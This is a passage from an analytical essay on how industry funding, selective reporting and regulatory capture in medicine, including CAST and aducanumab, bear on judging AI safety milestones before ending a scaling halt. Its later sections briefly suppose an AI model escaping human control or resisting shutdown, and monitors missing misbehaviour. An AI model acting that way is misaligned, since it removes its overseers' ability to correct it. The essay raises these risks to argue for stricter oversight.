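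More independent research does not necessarily protect the judge. If 200 teams test the method on ten flaws each, about eleven will see it catch eight or more, and the developer can forward eleven papers instead of one. A judge who has time to consult only five teams directly is then worse off than when there were fewer teams. Independent research helps more against a developer that has to produce its own lucky results, because the judge hears more results that the developer did not select. This is one reason Weatherall and colleagues think sharing other people's work can be a better strategy than producing one's own. Sharing is also cheaper and harder to dismiss as industry science.

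The simulated policymakers take every result at face value, which real ones might not. A judge would know that the developer had chosen which results to send her, but to correct for this she would need to know how many it had left out, and finding out would mean reading most of the literature herself. The simulation does suggest that judges should consult as many scientists as they can and check whether several reports describe the same experiment, and that funders should pay for a few large studies instead of many small ones.

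### Choosing the researchers

A lucky team's advantage disappears if it repeats the experiment. If the team that saw eight out of ten flaws caught planted another 100, it would probably see about fifty caught. Repeating the experiment doesn't help if the team did well because of its methods. For example, it may plant flaws that are unusually easy to find, and so see 80% of them caught every time. More funding then produces more data, all accurately reported, and the judge becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

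Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, argue that selective industry funding skewed research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Manufacturers funded the quicker method and chose Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing more rigorously, the manufacturers cancelled his contracts. The quick method became standard even among researchers without industry money, until a large trial in 1989 showed that the drugs increased the risk of death.

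Morganroth held his views before any company paid him. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies could find researchers whose methods already favoured the drugs and make those researchers more productive, so they did not need to corrupt anyone.

In a simulation of this idea, twenty researchers test a drug that is slightly worse than no drug. Each researcher's methods make the drug look somewhat better or worse than it is. A company funds the researchers whose methods make the drug look better, so they run more trials. Researchers occasionally leave, and newcomers learn their methods from someone already in the field, most often from the most productive. Even modest industry funding made the community much less likely to conclude that withholding the drug is better. The company can succeed without its money changing anyone's mind, but only if researchers' methods differ to begin with.

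Holman and Bruner found that a public funder made matters worse when it rewarded the most productive researchers. To see why, suppose ten laboratories each test the method on 100 flaws a year. The method catches half the flaws in the nine laboratories that use realistic ones, while it catches 80% in the tenth, which uses easy ones.

| Extra money | Tests by the tenth laboratory | Tests by the other nine | Flaws caught overall |
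|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 53% |
| Developer pays the tenth for 900 more tests | 1,000 | 900 | 66% |
| Public funder then pays the most productive laboratory for 1,000 more | 2,000 | 900 | 71% |
| Public funder instead splits those 1,000 tests evenly | 1,100 | 1,800 | 61% |

The public funder in the third row has no bias towards the developer, but it rewards the laboratory with the most output, which is the one the developer chose. In the simulation, the community did better when the public funder ignored work that industry had paid for. That policy would also help in this example, because all ten laboratories would tie at 100 tests, leading to the even split.

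Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that no company knows in advance whose methods will favour it. In their version, the company learns this by funding researchers and seeing what they find, and it still disrupts the consensus. They also added a second funder that chose researchers at random. This made it harder for the company to pull the community towards the wrong answer, though the company sometimes still prevented agreement on the right one. Random funding is more reasonable than it may sound, because most lotteries for research money first remove weak applications.

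These simulations show that honest researchers can produce a misleading literature, but not how often this happens or how large the effect is. Answering those questions requires data, most of which come from medicine.

### What medicine has measured

Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has reviewed the influence of industry sponsorship several times. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier edition of the review, which covered 48 studies and found that industry-sponsored research was more likely to report that a treatment worked, less likely to find harms and more likely to reach a favourable conclusion. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the 2017 edition covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials and had the same or similar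 findings.

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto point out that the sponsored trials did at least as well as independent ones on standard checks of method, and sometimes better. An auditor who graded each trial separately would therefore have missed the problem.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those where industry shared the cost. Part of this gap may be innocent, because a company that has studied a drug for years will avoid paying for a large trial that it expects to fail.

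Comparing the published and filed versions of the same trials rules out that explanation. A company seeking approval in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the FDA, whatever the results. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a 2008 study in which Erick Turner and colleagues compared those files with the journals for 74 trials of twelve antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 trials positive, and 37 of them were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, compared with 51% of all the trials in the FDA's files. The drugs' average advantage over a placebo looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

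*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* followed a larger set of 105 antidepressant trials, 52 of them negative or questionable. Only 25 of the 52 were published in a journal. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or changed the main outcome, and five more had abstracts concluding that the treatment worked, so at most ten of the 52 still looked like failures.

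Reporting of antidepressant trials has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11%. They exaggerated the drugs' effect by half as much as before, and not at all when the analysis included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Turner and colleagues give much of the credit to rules requiring companies to register trials in advance, though they cannot rule out that public pressure alone would have been enough.

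Sponsored research doesn't always exaggerate. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that in animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, researchers without industry money reported larger benefits than those with it. One possible reason is that a company deciding whether to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a drug needs to know if it works. If so, a developer's private research may be quite accurate when it informs the developer's own decisions, and less so when it is meant for outside judges. But 95% of the industry-sponsored statin papers drew favourable conclusions, compared with 75% of the others.

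### Who pays for alignment research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, compiled in mid-2026, estimates how much the main outside funders will give in 2026. Its figures add up to about $1.8 billion, with some double counting. More than half comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026, about 14% of the total. The $250 million is a guess, and it also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people.

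Direct grants understate the financial connection to developers. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round, announced in 2021, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the organisation now called Macroscopic Ventures. Funders associated with these investors account for nearly two-thirds of the bulletin's 2026 total. Some of the investors may have since sold or given away their shares, and investing in a developer doesn't make someone its advocate. Tallinn's priorities as a donor include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which a developer with idle chips wouldn't choose to promote.

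The connection may become much closer. In January 2026 Anthropic's seven co-founders promised to give away 80% of their wealth. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentary, estimates from reported ownership stakes that this could amount to $37.8 billion, about twenty times the bulletin's total for 2026. The founders have not named recipients, but if even a small fraction went to the field, people made rich by one developer would be among its largest funders.

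The bulletin leaves out what developers spend on their own safety teams. That spending could exceed everything that outside funders give, so developers' overall share of spending on alignment research is unknown.

A developer can fund research without choosing who receives the money. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company contributed $7.5 million to a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, which was about a fifth of the fund's total. The institute had already vetted the projects, and OpenAI says its grant does not influence the selection. This removes most of the opportunity for selective funding, though a developer disappointed by the results could still decline to contribute again.

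Organisations that test models often have a mixture of funders. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, lists its income in *Funders*. Most of it comes from donations, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, but Epoch has also done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It looks for full editorial independence in the projects it accepts. After a dispute about its best-known test, it also promised to disclose industry sponsorship and any agreement on access to data.

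### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous best of 2.0%. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support the same day, in a revised version of its paper. A LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January 2025, and *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) covered the reaction.

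Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. Epoch had asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that the sponsor was an AI company, although the contract had allowed Epoch to tell them so.

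There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and the company had agreed verbally not to. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI had reported its score accurately. But he said Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the reserved problems, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

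FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, so no safety decision depended on it, but the episode shows a weakness in one remedy for selective funding. Holman and Bruner's public funder did best when it ignored industry-funded work, and a judge could discount sponsored evidence in the same way. But both would need to know who the sponsor was, and for several weeks, mathematicians who had written the FrontierMath problems did not know who had sponsored their work.

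### What nobody has measured in alignment research

No study has measured a funding effect in alignment research, meaning a tendency for researchers with developer funding to reach more optimistic conclusions. The closest work is probably *A genealogy of AI safety*, a dataset of 323 events, 129 organisations and people, and 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. Its compiler found that money and research attention rarely moved together, and that one tended to follow the other by years. This finding concerns which subjects attract money and doesn't address what funded researchers conclude.

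The medical comparisons would be difficult to repeat in alignment research. Turner could detect missing trials because the FDA had a complete list, and he could compare the rest because they all tested whether a drug relieved depression. Alignment researchers have no such list, and they study many questions with many methods. One could still take a single question, such as how often a monitoring system misses a model's misbehaviour, and compare the results by source of funding. But any difference would be hard to interpret, because researchers at AI developers usually work with newer models and more computing power.

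I would not apply the 32% figure from antidepressants to alignment research, but I would be surprised if the field were immune, because the conditions that produced a misleading consensus in the simulations seem to be present. Researchers use very different methods, many experiments are small, effects are often uncertain, and governments consult relatively few experts. A halt would add a sponsor with billions of dollars depending on the conclusion.

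### Separating access from money

Only developers have the most capable models, along with the computing power to experiment on them and many of the people who understand them best. A judge who ignored all developer-funded research would therefore lose some of the most relevant evidence. OpenAI makes part of this case in its grant announcement. It says that frontier laboratories are uniquely positioned to do work that depends on such models, but that they have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research.

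By this argument, researchers need access to developers' models, but not necessarily their money. A public fund could pay a team, and a treaty could oblige the developer to let that team study its model. METR already works in roughly this way, because it has reduced its dependence on developers' money, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But it can still test a model before release only if the company agrees.

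That remaining dependence could reproduce the problem. Suppose the developer in the ten-laboratory example pays nobody but gives only the tenth laboratory access to its newest model. The tenth will publish the only results on that model, which will show 80% of flaws caught. Someone other than the developer would have to choose who gets access, perhaps by drawing lots among qualified teams, as Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto suggest for grants. Computing power is easier to deal with because a public fund can rent it or charge developers for it. Paying auditors without making them dependent is a related problem.

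The shortage of people is harder to solve. Developers pay far more than universities or governments, and someone who leaves a developer soon lacks first-hand knowledge of its latest models. Much of the evidence for any milestone will therefore keep coming from developers' own staff. The judge could at least ask each developer to list the safety projects it had started, including those it had cancelled and what they had found. Such a list from the heart-drug manufacturers would have included Winkle's contracts.

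## What drug approval shows

The companies that cancelled Roger Winkle's contracts could not sell a heart drug in the United States without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Drug approval is the longest-running system in which a research result releases very large sums of money, and most of its rules make sense only if the people producing the evidence want a particular answer. *Certified Safe* (2024) argues that governments should seriously consider similar approval regulation for frontier AI, though it lists several things they would need to work on first.

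### From laboratory to pharmacy

A company cannot legally sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so the company pays for the evidence and bears the cost of delay. According to Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a company typically tests thousands of compounds to find one worth trying in people. Human trials then last five to ten years, and about 90% of the drugs that enter them never reach the market.

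The trials come in phases. In phase 1, researchers look for a safe dose in a few dozen volunteers, and in phase 2 they look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Before phase 3, the company usually agrees with the FDA on a primary endpoint, the main outcome the drug has to improve, and on how to analyse it. It also registers the trial on a public website.

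The company then files an application that can run to 100,000 pages and must include the results of all its trials. FDA statisticians obtain the raw data and check whether they can reproduce the company's findings. Medical journal reviewers usually see only summary figures, which is one reason Turner (2005), in *Correction/clarification about FDA review documents*, trusts FDA reviews more. Turner once worked as an FDA reviewer, but his view is supported by his later comparison of antidepressant trials, in which the results looked much more favorable in the journals than in the FDA's files.

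For difficult cases, the FDA can ask an advisory committee of outside experts to question both sides in public and vote, though it does not have to follow the vote. It approves drugs for particular uses and doses, with warnings about known dangers. After approval, the company must report injuries, and the FDA can demand further trials, add warnings or seek the drug's withdrawal. The FDA receives 100 to 150 applications a year and approves only about 60% of them, even though companies have already abandoned most of their candidates before applying.

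### A drug that did what it was supposed to do

The heart-drug manufacturers had backed the quicker tests, which counted extra heartbeats instead of deaths. A quick measurement accepted in place of the outcome that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce many extra beats, so doctors reasoned that a drug that suppressed those beats would save lives.

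The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), a large 1989 trial, tested this reasoning on heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. Its investigators gave the drugs to 2,309 patients and kept the 1,727 whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients, all of whom had passed the surrogate test, to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo.

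The *Preliminary report* (1989) recorded 56 deaths among the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) and 22 among the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%) over an average of ten months. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The final count, in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on the placebo. This was causal Goodhart, because extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart and removing them did not repair the damage. The drugs also did some harm.

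Drug manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs when the results came out. Their doctors had not noticed the problem and probably could not have. A doctor with twenty patients like those in CAST would expect one or two to die within ten months on the drugs, and perhaps one without them. Only a large trial with a placebo group could show the difference, and a public funder, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), sponsored CAST.

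The FDA approved the drugs for life-threatening heart rhythms, and for less severe ones with symptoms if a doctor judged the benefit worth the risk. Maloney's *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1989), an editorial by a cardiologist, describes how the drugs also became very popular for milder problems outside the approved uses, helped by advertisements that played down their dangers. Likewise, a judge who approves a safety method for one kind of AI model should expect developers to use it on others.

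*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a recent review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the CAST result from recent heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions. If so, some patients have gone without a useful drug because of a false fail. Both this error and the original mistake arose because doctors assumed that a result would carry over to patients nobody had studied.

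### Aducanumab

Since 1992 the FDA has had a formal process, called accelerated approval, for approving drugs based on surrogates. The agency can approve a drug for a serious disease without proof that it benefits patients, provided that a surrogate suggests it will and the company later runs a confirmatory trial. In 2021 the FDA used this process to approve aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, after it failed to win ordinary approval.

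Biogen tested aducanumab in two large trials whose main outcome was a score of mental decline. It stopped both in March 2019 because success looked very unlikely, as *A review of public comments* recounts. In October it announced that it had analysed a larger set of data and would apply for approval. In November 2020 the FDA's advisory committee voted overwhelmingly that the evidence did not show that the drug worked.

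The drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee never discussed whether this was an acceptable surrogate for clinical benefit, because a senior FDA official had indicated that the agency was not considering accelerated approval. On 7 June 2021, the FDA granted accelerated approval because the drug cleared amyloid. According to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*, it gave Biogen up to nine years to complete a confirmatory trial. By September, three of the advisers had resigned.

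Biogen had fixed its main outcome in advance, the FDA had the raw data, and independent experts had voted in public. These safeguards failed because the outcome was switched by the FDA itself, not by the sponsor, as is more usual. A rule could at least require an agency that might accept a surrogate to ask its advisers about it before they vote.

Biogen estimated that its Alzheimer's drug would bring in $18 billion a year at its peak, according to an 18-month investigation by two US House committees (Medical Xpress, 2022). At the launch price of $56,000 a year, Biogen could have reached that figure with about 320,000 patients, roughly 5% of Americans with Alzheimer's. Each month of delay at that peak would have cost it $1.5 billion in revenue. The investigators found that FDA staff had failed to document some of their contacts with Biogen and had worked with it on a joint briefing document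 for the advisory committee. The FDA and Biogen both defended the approval, according to Fortune's *Alzheimer's drug approval by FDA 'rife with irregularities,' Congress finds* (2022).

A separate decision by Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited the damage. In April 2022 it restricted coverage of the drug to patients in randomised trials. *Disease Modifying Monoclonal Antibodies and Symptomatic Pharmacological Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that Biogen discontinued the drug in January 2024, saying that it was moving resources elsewhere and denying any concern about safety or effectiveness. A developer with permission to resume scaling would not need anyone like Medicare to pay for it, at least while investors were willing to fund it.

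Aducanumab may not be typical. The US health department's inspector general examined 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three (HHS OIG, *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, 2025). The inspectors picked ten of those drugs because of existing concerns (AJMC, 2025), so the proportion among all accelerated approvals is probably lower. Amyloid may also turn out to be a reasonable surrogate, since lecanemab, another antibody that clears it, later slowed mental decline modestly in a large trial. But the FDA did not have that result in 2021, and its conditions for aducanumab would have let Biogen sell the drug for most of a decade before anyone knew whether it worked.

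### Deadlines for the judge

The judge's own performance can also come under Goodhart pressure. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing their applications, and in return the FDA has promised to decide most of them by a deadline. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in 2008 the FDA was promising to decide 90% of applications within ten months, and that fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on new drug reviews. Anyone can check whether the FDA met a deadline, but it can take years to find out whether its decision was right.

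Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before the FDA's review deadline were more likely to prove dangerous. The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures. These showed that 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline between 1993 and 2005 later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

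Those percentages amount to about thirteen drugs in one group and eleven in the other. The difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but it would not be if four of the thirteen drugs had been wrongly counted as dangerous. Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings and accused the FDA of missing many more, so the result depends heavily on who compiled the list.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined a later study by Carpenter and colleagues, using what they considered cleaner data and better controls. They found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so he had a reason to prefer that result, but Carpenter's study did contain errors. The effect of formal deadlines remains uncertain.

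Cohen and colleagues found a similar pattern where no formal deadline exists. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea approved 18.6% of drugs in December, when an even spread would be about 8.3%. American approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving but not before Lunar New Year, while Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year but not before Thanksgiving, so features of the drugs are unlikely to explain the pattern. Cohen and colleagues think that officials were trying to finish pending work before the holidays. They found no sign that American companies timed their applications to arrive in December. The FDA's reporting year ends in September, so annual reporting probably doesn't explain the December rise in American approvals.

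Drugs approved in these rushes had more reports of serious harm, particularly those approved in a busy December after a slow year. Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that the rushes lead to 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, using data that miss many injuries and contain more reports about drugs that more people take. They suggest that reviewers rushing to finish tend to approve drugs because people judge a regulator by how many it approves. They propose, among other remedies, holding some drugs approved in busy periods for a second review.

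Whoever decides whether an AI halt can end would probably face more deadline pressure than drug regulators do at the end of the calendar year. A treaty might expire on a set date, as in Finke's five-year plan, or governments might want an answer before a summit. If the judge has not finished by then, scaling has to remain halted by default. Otherwise, developers will gain by submitting large amounts of complicated evidence shortly before the deadline.

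### Success rates before and after registration

Pre-specification means fixing the tests, thresholds and analysis in writing before results exist. Without it, researchers can measure many things and report only the results that came out well, which, like repeated testing, makes a false positive more likely.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. None of the earlier teams had registered their trials in advance, while all the later teams had, on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry that opened in 2000.

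Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, nearly half might have reported success, close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin considered other explanations. The share of trials using placebos barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so a shift toward comparing drugs with effective treatments was unlikely to be the cause. Companies were still involved, with 23 of the 25 later trials receiving some industry money or free drugs. Large NHLBI trials nearly always reach publication, which makes it less likely that journals had simply started publishing more disappointing results. The FDA had already approved all the treatments in these trials, which weighs against a shortage of good new drugs. Kaplan and Irvin took two other possibilities more seriously. Ordinary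 care for heart patients had improved, leaving less room for a drug to help, and NHLBI had become much more involved in designing trials.

The tables in their paper suggest another explanation. The main outcome was a surrogate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, in about half of the earlier trials and in hardly any of the later ones. Surrogates are usually easier to improve than survival.

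| Main outcome | Trials showing benefit, before 2000 | Trials showing benefit, from 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, such as blood pressure or artery width | 10 of 16 | 1 of 4 |
| Death, heart attack, stroke or similar event | 7 of 14 | 1 of 21 |
| All | 17 of 30 | 2 of 25 |

A few outcomes could go in either of the first two rows. But even among trials that counted deaths and other serious events, the success rate fell from half to about one in twenty, so the move away from surrogates explains only a small part of the drop. The only later trial to succeed on a surrogate, in Native Americans with diabetes, found thinner artery walls but no reduction in deaths or heart attacks, and more side effects.

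Registration began for every trial in the sample at the same time, so the sample has no unregistered trials after 2000 for comparison. Kaplan and Irvin therefore do not claim that registration caused the fall. It very likely caused some of it, because their count of other significant measures shows how much room for choice the investigators had lost. The 57% and 8% figures are a poor basis for estimating how much of a fall to expect from pre-specifying AI milestones, because they combine the effects of several changes that happened in the same few years.

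### What happens when nobody checks the register

A public register helps only if someone compares it with what researchers eventually report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report their planned outcomes and disclose any changes, but 58 of the 67 trials broke it.

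The trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes, more than five per trial, without disclosing that these were new. The 58 cases were not equally serious. Trials averaged about twelve secondary outcomes, and leaving out one counted as a breach, though it would rarely mislead anyone. The 13 trials that left out at least one main outcome are more worrying. Disclosed changes did not count against a trial, because researchers sometimes have good reasons for making them. Goldacre and colleagues added two outcomes to their own study after it had begun, and disclosed this.

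They then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter, and *The Lancet* published most of them, after an average delay of 150 days. Some editors seemed not to understand the standard their journals had endorsed, and the *New England Journal* replied that it used its judgement about which outcomes to report.

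Each trial took between one and seven hours to check, so one person could have checked the whole set in a few weeks or months. But nobody at the journals had that job, and the people who did the checking had no power over the published record. An FDA statistician who finds a missing outcome can delay a drug worth billions. A treaty that uses AI milestones would need to give somebody both the task of comparing a developer's report with its registered plan and the authority to reject the report.

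Many researchers also avoid registering their trials at all. *Registration of published randomized trials* estimates that the registered share of published trials rose from 25% in 2005, five years after ClinicalTrials.gov opened, to 52% in 2015. NHLBI's record was better because the institute paid for the trials and could require registration.

### Too slow

Critics of the FDA have long complained that it demands too much evidence. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had hurt patients overall. The number of new drugs had fallen by more than half, and he found little evidence that most of the missing drugs would have been useless.

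Later economists disputed how much of the decline to blame on the law. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain during the 1960s, when it had no comparable requirement, though the fall was less steep. A count of new drugs also gives a slight variation on an existing pill the same weight as a cure. But Peltzman's main point still holds despite these objections. If a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, delaying it by a year for extra testing means that 5,000 people die whom it would have saved, and nobody can identify them.

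Cohen and colleagues concede that if regulators are generally too cautious, rushing in December might help patients on balance by getting good drugs approved sooner, despite the extra injuries. Their data include the harms of approved drugs but not the benefits, so they cannot tell whether it does. They add that an overly cautious regulator should relax its standards all year, not only for drugs under review in December.

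The argument for speed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that something is safe, and a year of further testing would catch half of the dangerous cases. Waiting costs a year of benefits in the 90% of cases where it was safe all along. It also avoids a 5% chance of disaster. If *b* is the benefit of one year and *L* is the loss from a false pass, waiting is worth it when

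$$0.05\,L > 0.9\,b$$

or when a false pass would do more harm than 18 years of benefits would do good. Few drugs are that bad, because doctors can stop prescribing them once the harm comes to light. An AI system that escaped human control could easily be, so the same reasoning that supports faster drug approval can support a slower restart. People who think that catastrophe is very unlikely would not start at 90%, and at 99% the threshold rises to 198 years of benefits. The disagreement is then about the probability of danger, and the history of drug regulation cannot settle that.

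### Few models and no placebo group

CAST needed 1,455 patients to show that two drugs more than doubled the death rate. Frontier developers release a handful of new models a year. If each of ten models had a 7.7% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 45% chance (0.923¹⁰) that none of them did. Ten models without a disaster would be some evidence against a 7.7% risk, but far from enough to rule it out.

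Developers can run a single model millions of times, which gives them more data than any drug trial. But like observing one patient for a million days, this teaches them a lot about that model and little about the next, which will be larger and more capable than any tested so far. Drug regulators have also seen thousands of promising compounds, so they know roughly how often one fails. Nobody has a comparable failure rate for alignment methods on models more capable than today's.

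A more serious difference is that alignment has no agreed endpoint. Medical researchers could discover that suppressing extra heartbeats was a bad surrogate because everyone agreed that deaths were what mattered, and deaths could be counted. Alignment researchers do not agree on what would show that a model more capable than any yet built is safe, and the outcome they most want to prevent has never happened. Every milestone proposed for ending a halt is therefore a surrogate. Resuming scaling because one had been met would resemble accelerated approval, with the restart itself as the confirmatory trial. That precedent is not encouraging, since HHS OIG's *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* records concerns that companies run their confirmatory trials late and that the FDA does little about it.

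Drugs can also be recalled. The board monitoring CAST saw the interim death figures on 11 April 1989, and by the end of that month the FDA and the manufacturers had urged doctors to stop using the drugs for milder conditions. The harm fell on people who took the drugs and ended when they stopped taking them. A developer can delete a model it still controls, but not copies that it has published or that someone has stolen. If a model is capable enough to resist being shut down, there may be no chance to correct a mistake. If that happened, warning signs like the first few dozen excess deaths from a drug would come too late to use.

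Drug companies also have a commercial reason to point out flaws in a rival's application, because they can go on selling their own drugs if the FDA rejects it. AI developers would have no such reason if a single research result ended a halt for all of them, since accepting it would benefit them all. Granting permission to one developer at a time would restore some rivalry, but it would also let the first to pass get ahead.

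In some respects AI would be easier to regulate than drugs. A drug trial takes years and cannot ethically give people a treatment expected to harm them. An FDA reviewer can recalculate a company's results but cannot rerun its trial. A judge with access to an AI model could run a new test within days, repeat it with different questions, or train a small copy to misbehave and see whether the developer's method catches it. The small copy trained without the method would serve as a placebo group, though the comparison would hold only for small models.

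The parts of drug approval worth copying are therefore mostly those that control what the developer and the judge can do with evidence. A developer can register its tests before running them and hand over complete results whether it passes or fails, and neither step requires thousands of patients. Advisers can vote on every ground the judge might use, which the aducanumab committee could not. Like a drug label, a permit can specify what the judge has accepted, including the method, model size and use. CAST suggests that a label achieves little on its own, so the judge would also need to be able to inspect AI training runs afterwards to check whether developers were following the permit.

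Drug regulators gain confidence by watching thousands of patients for years and withdrawing a drug if patients start to die. Those who judge AI milestones don't have that source of confidence, so they should require more independent kinds of evidence than the FDA does and, when they get it, permit a much smaller step than drug approval allows.

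## Regulatory capture and decisions to restart

Good evidence protects the public only if decision-makers act on it, as the approval of the drug aducanumab showed. Critics of such decisions often blame regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads its regulator to favour the industry's interests over the public's. A halt on AI scaling would give developers an unusually strong motive to try to capture their regulator.

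### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in a 1971 article. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires the regulation that governs it, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that costs ten million customers $5 each and earns five companies $10 million each will have five determined supporters and hardly any active opponents. Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from who gained from it.

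Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject the inference that a regulator has been captured because its decision benefits industry, since nearly every rule benefits someone. Lifting an AI halt would enrich developers whether or not scaling was safe, so their profits would not show whether the people who approved the restart had been captured.

Under Carpenter and Moss's stricter definition, regulation is captured only if it moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture must therefore give an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, and show that policy shifted away from it and that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused a good part of the shift. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest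 from the laws a legislature has passed. A resumption criterion agreed before any results are in could serve the same purpose, because observers could compare the decision on resuming scaling with it.

Requiring evidence of intent rules out some famous examples. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's wish for supervision while supervising very little, and to take the railroads' view more often as it aged. Scholars have repeatedly cited the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases.

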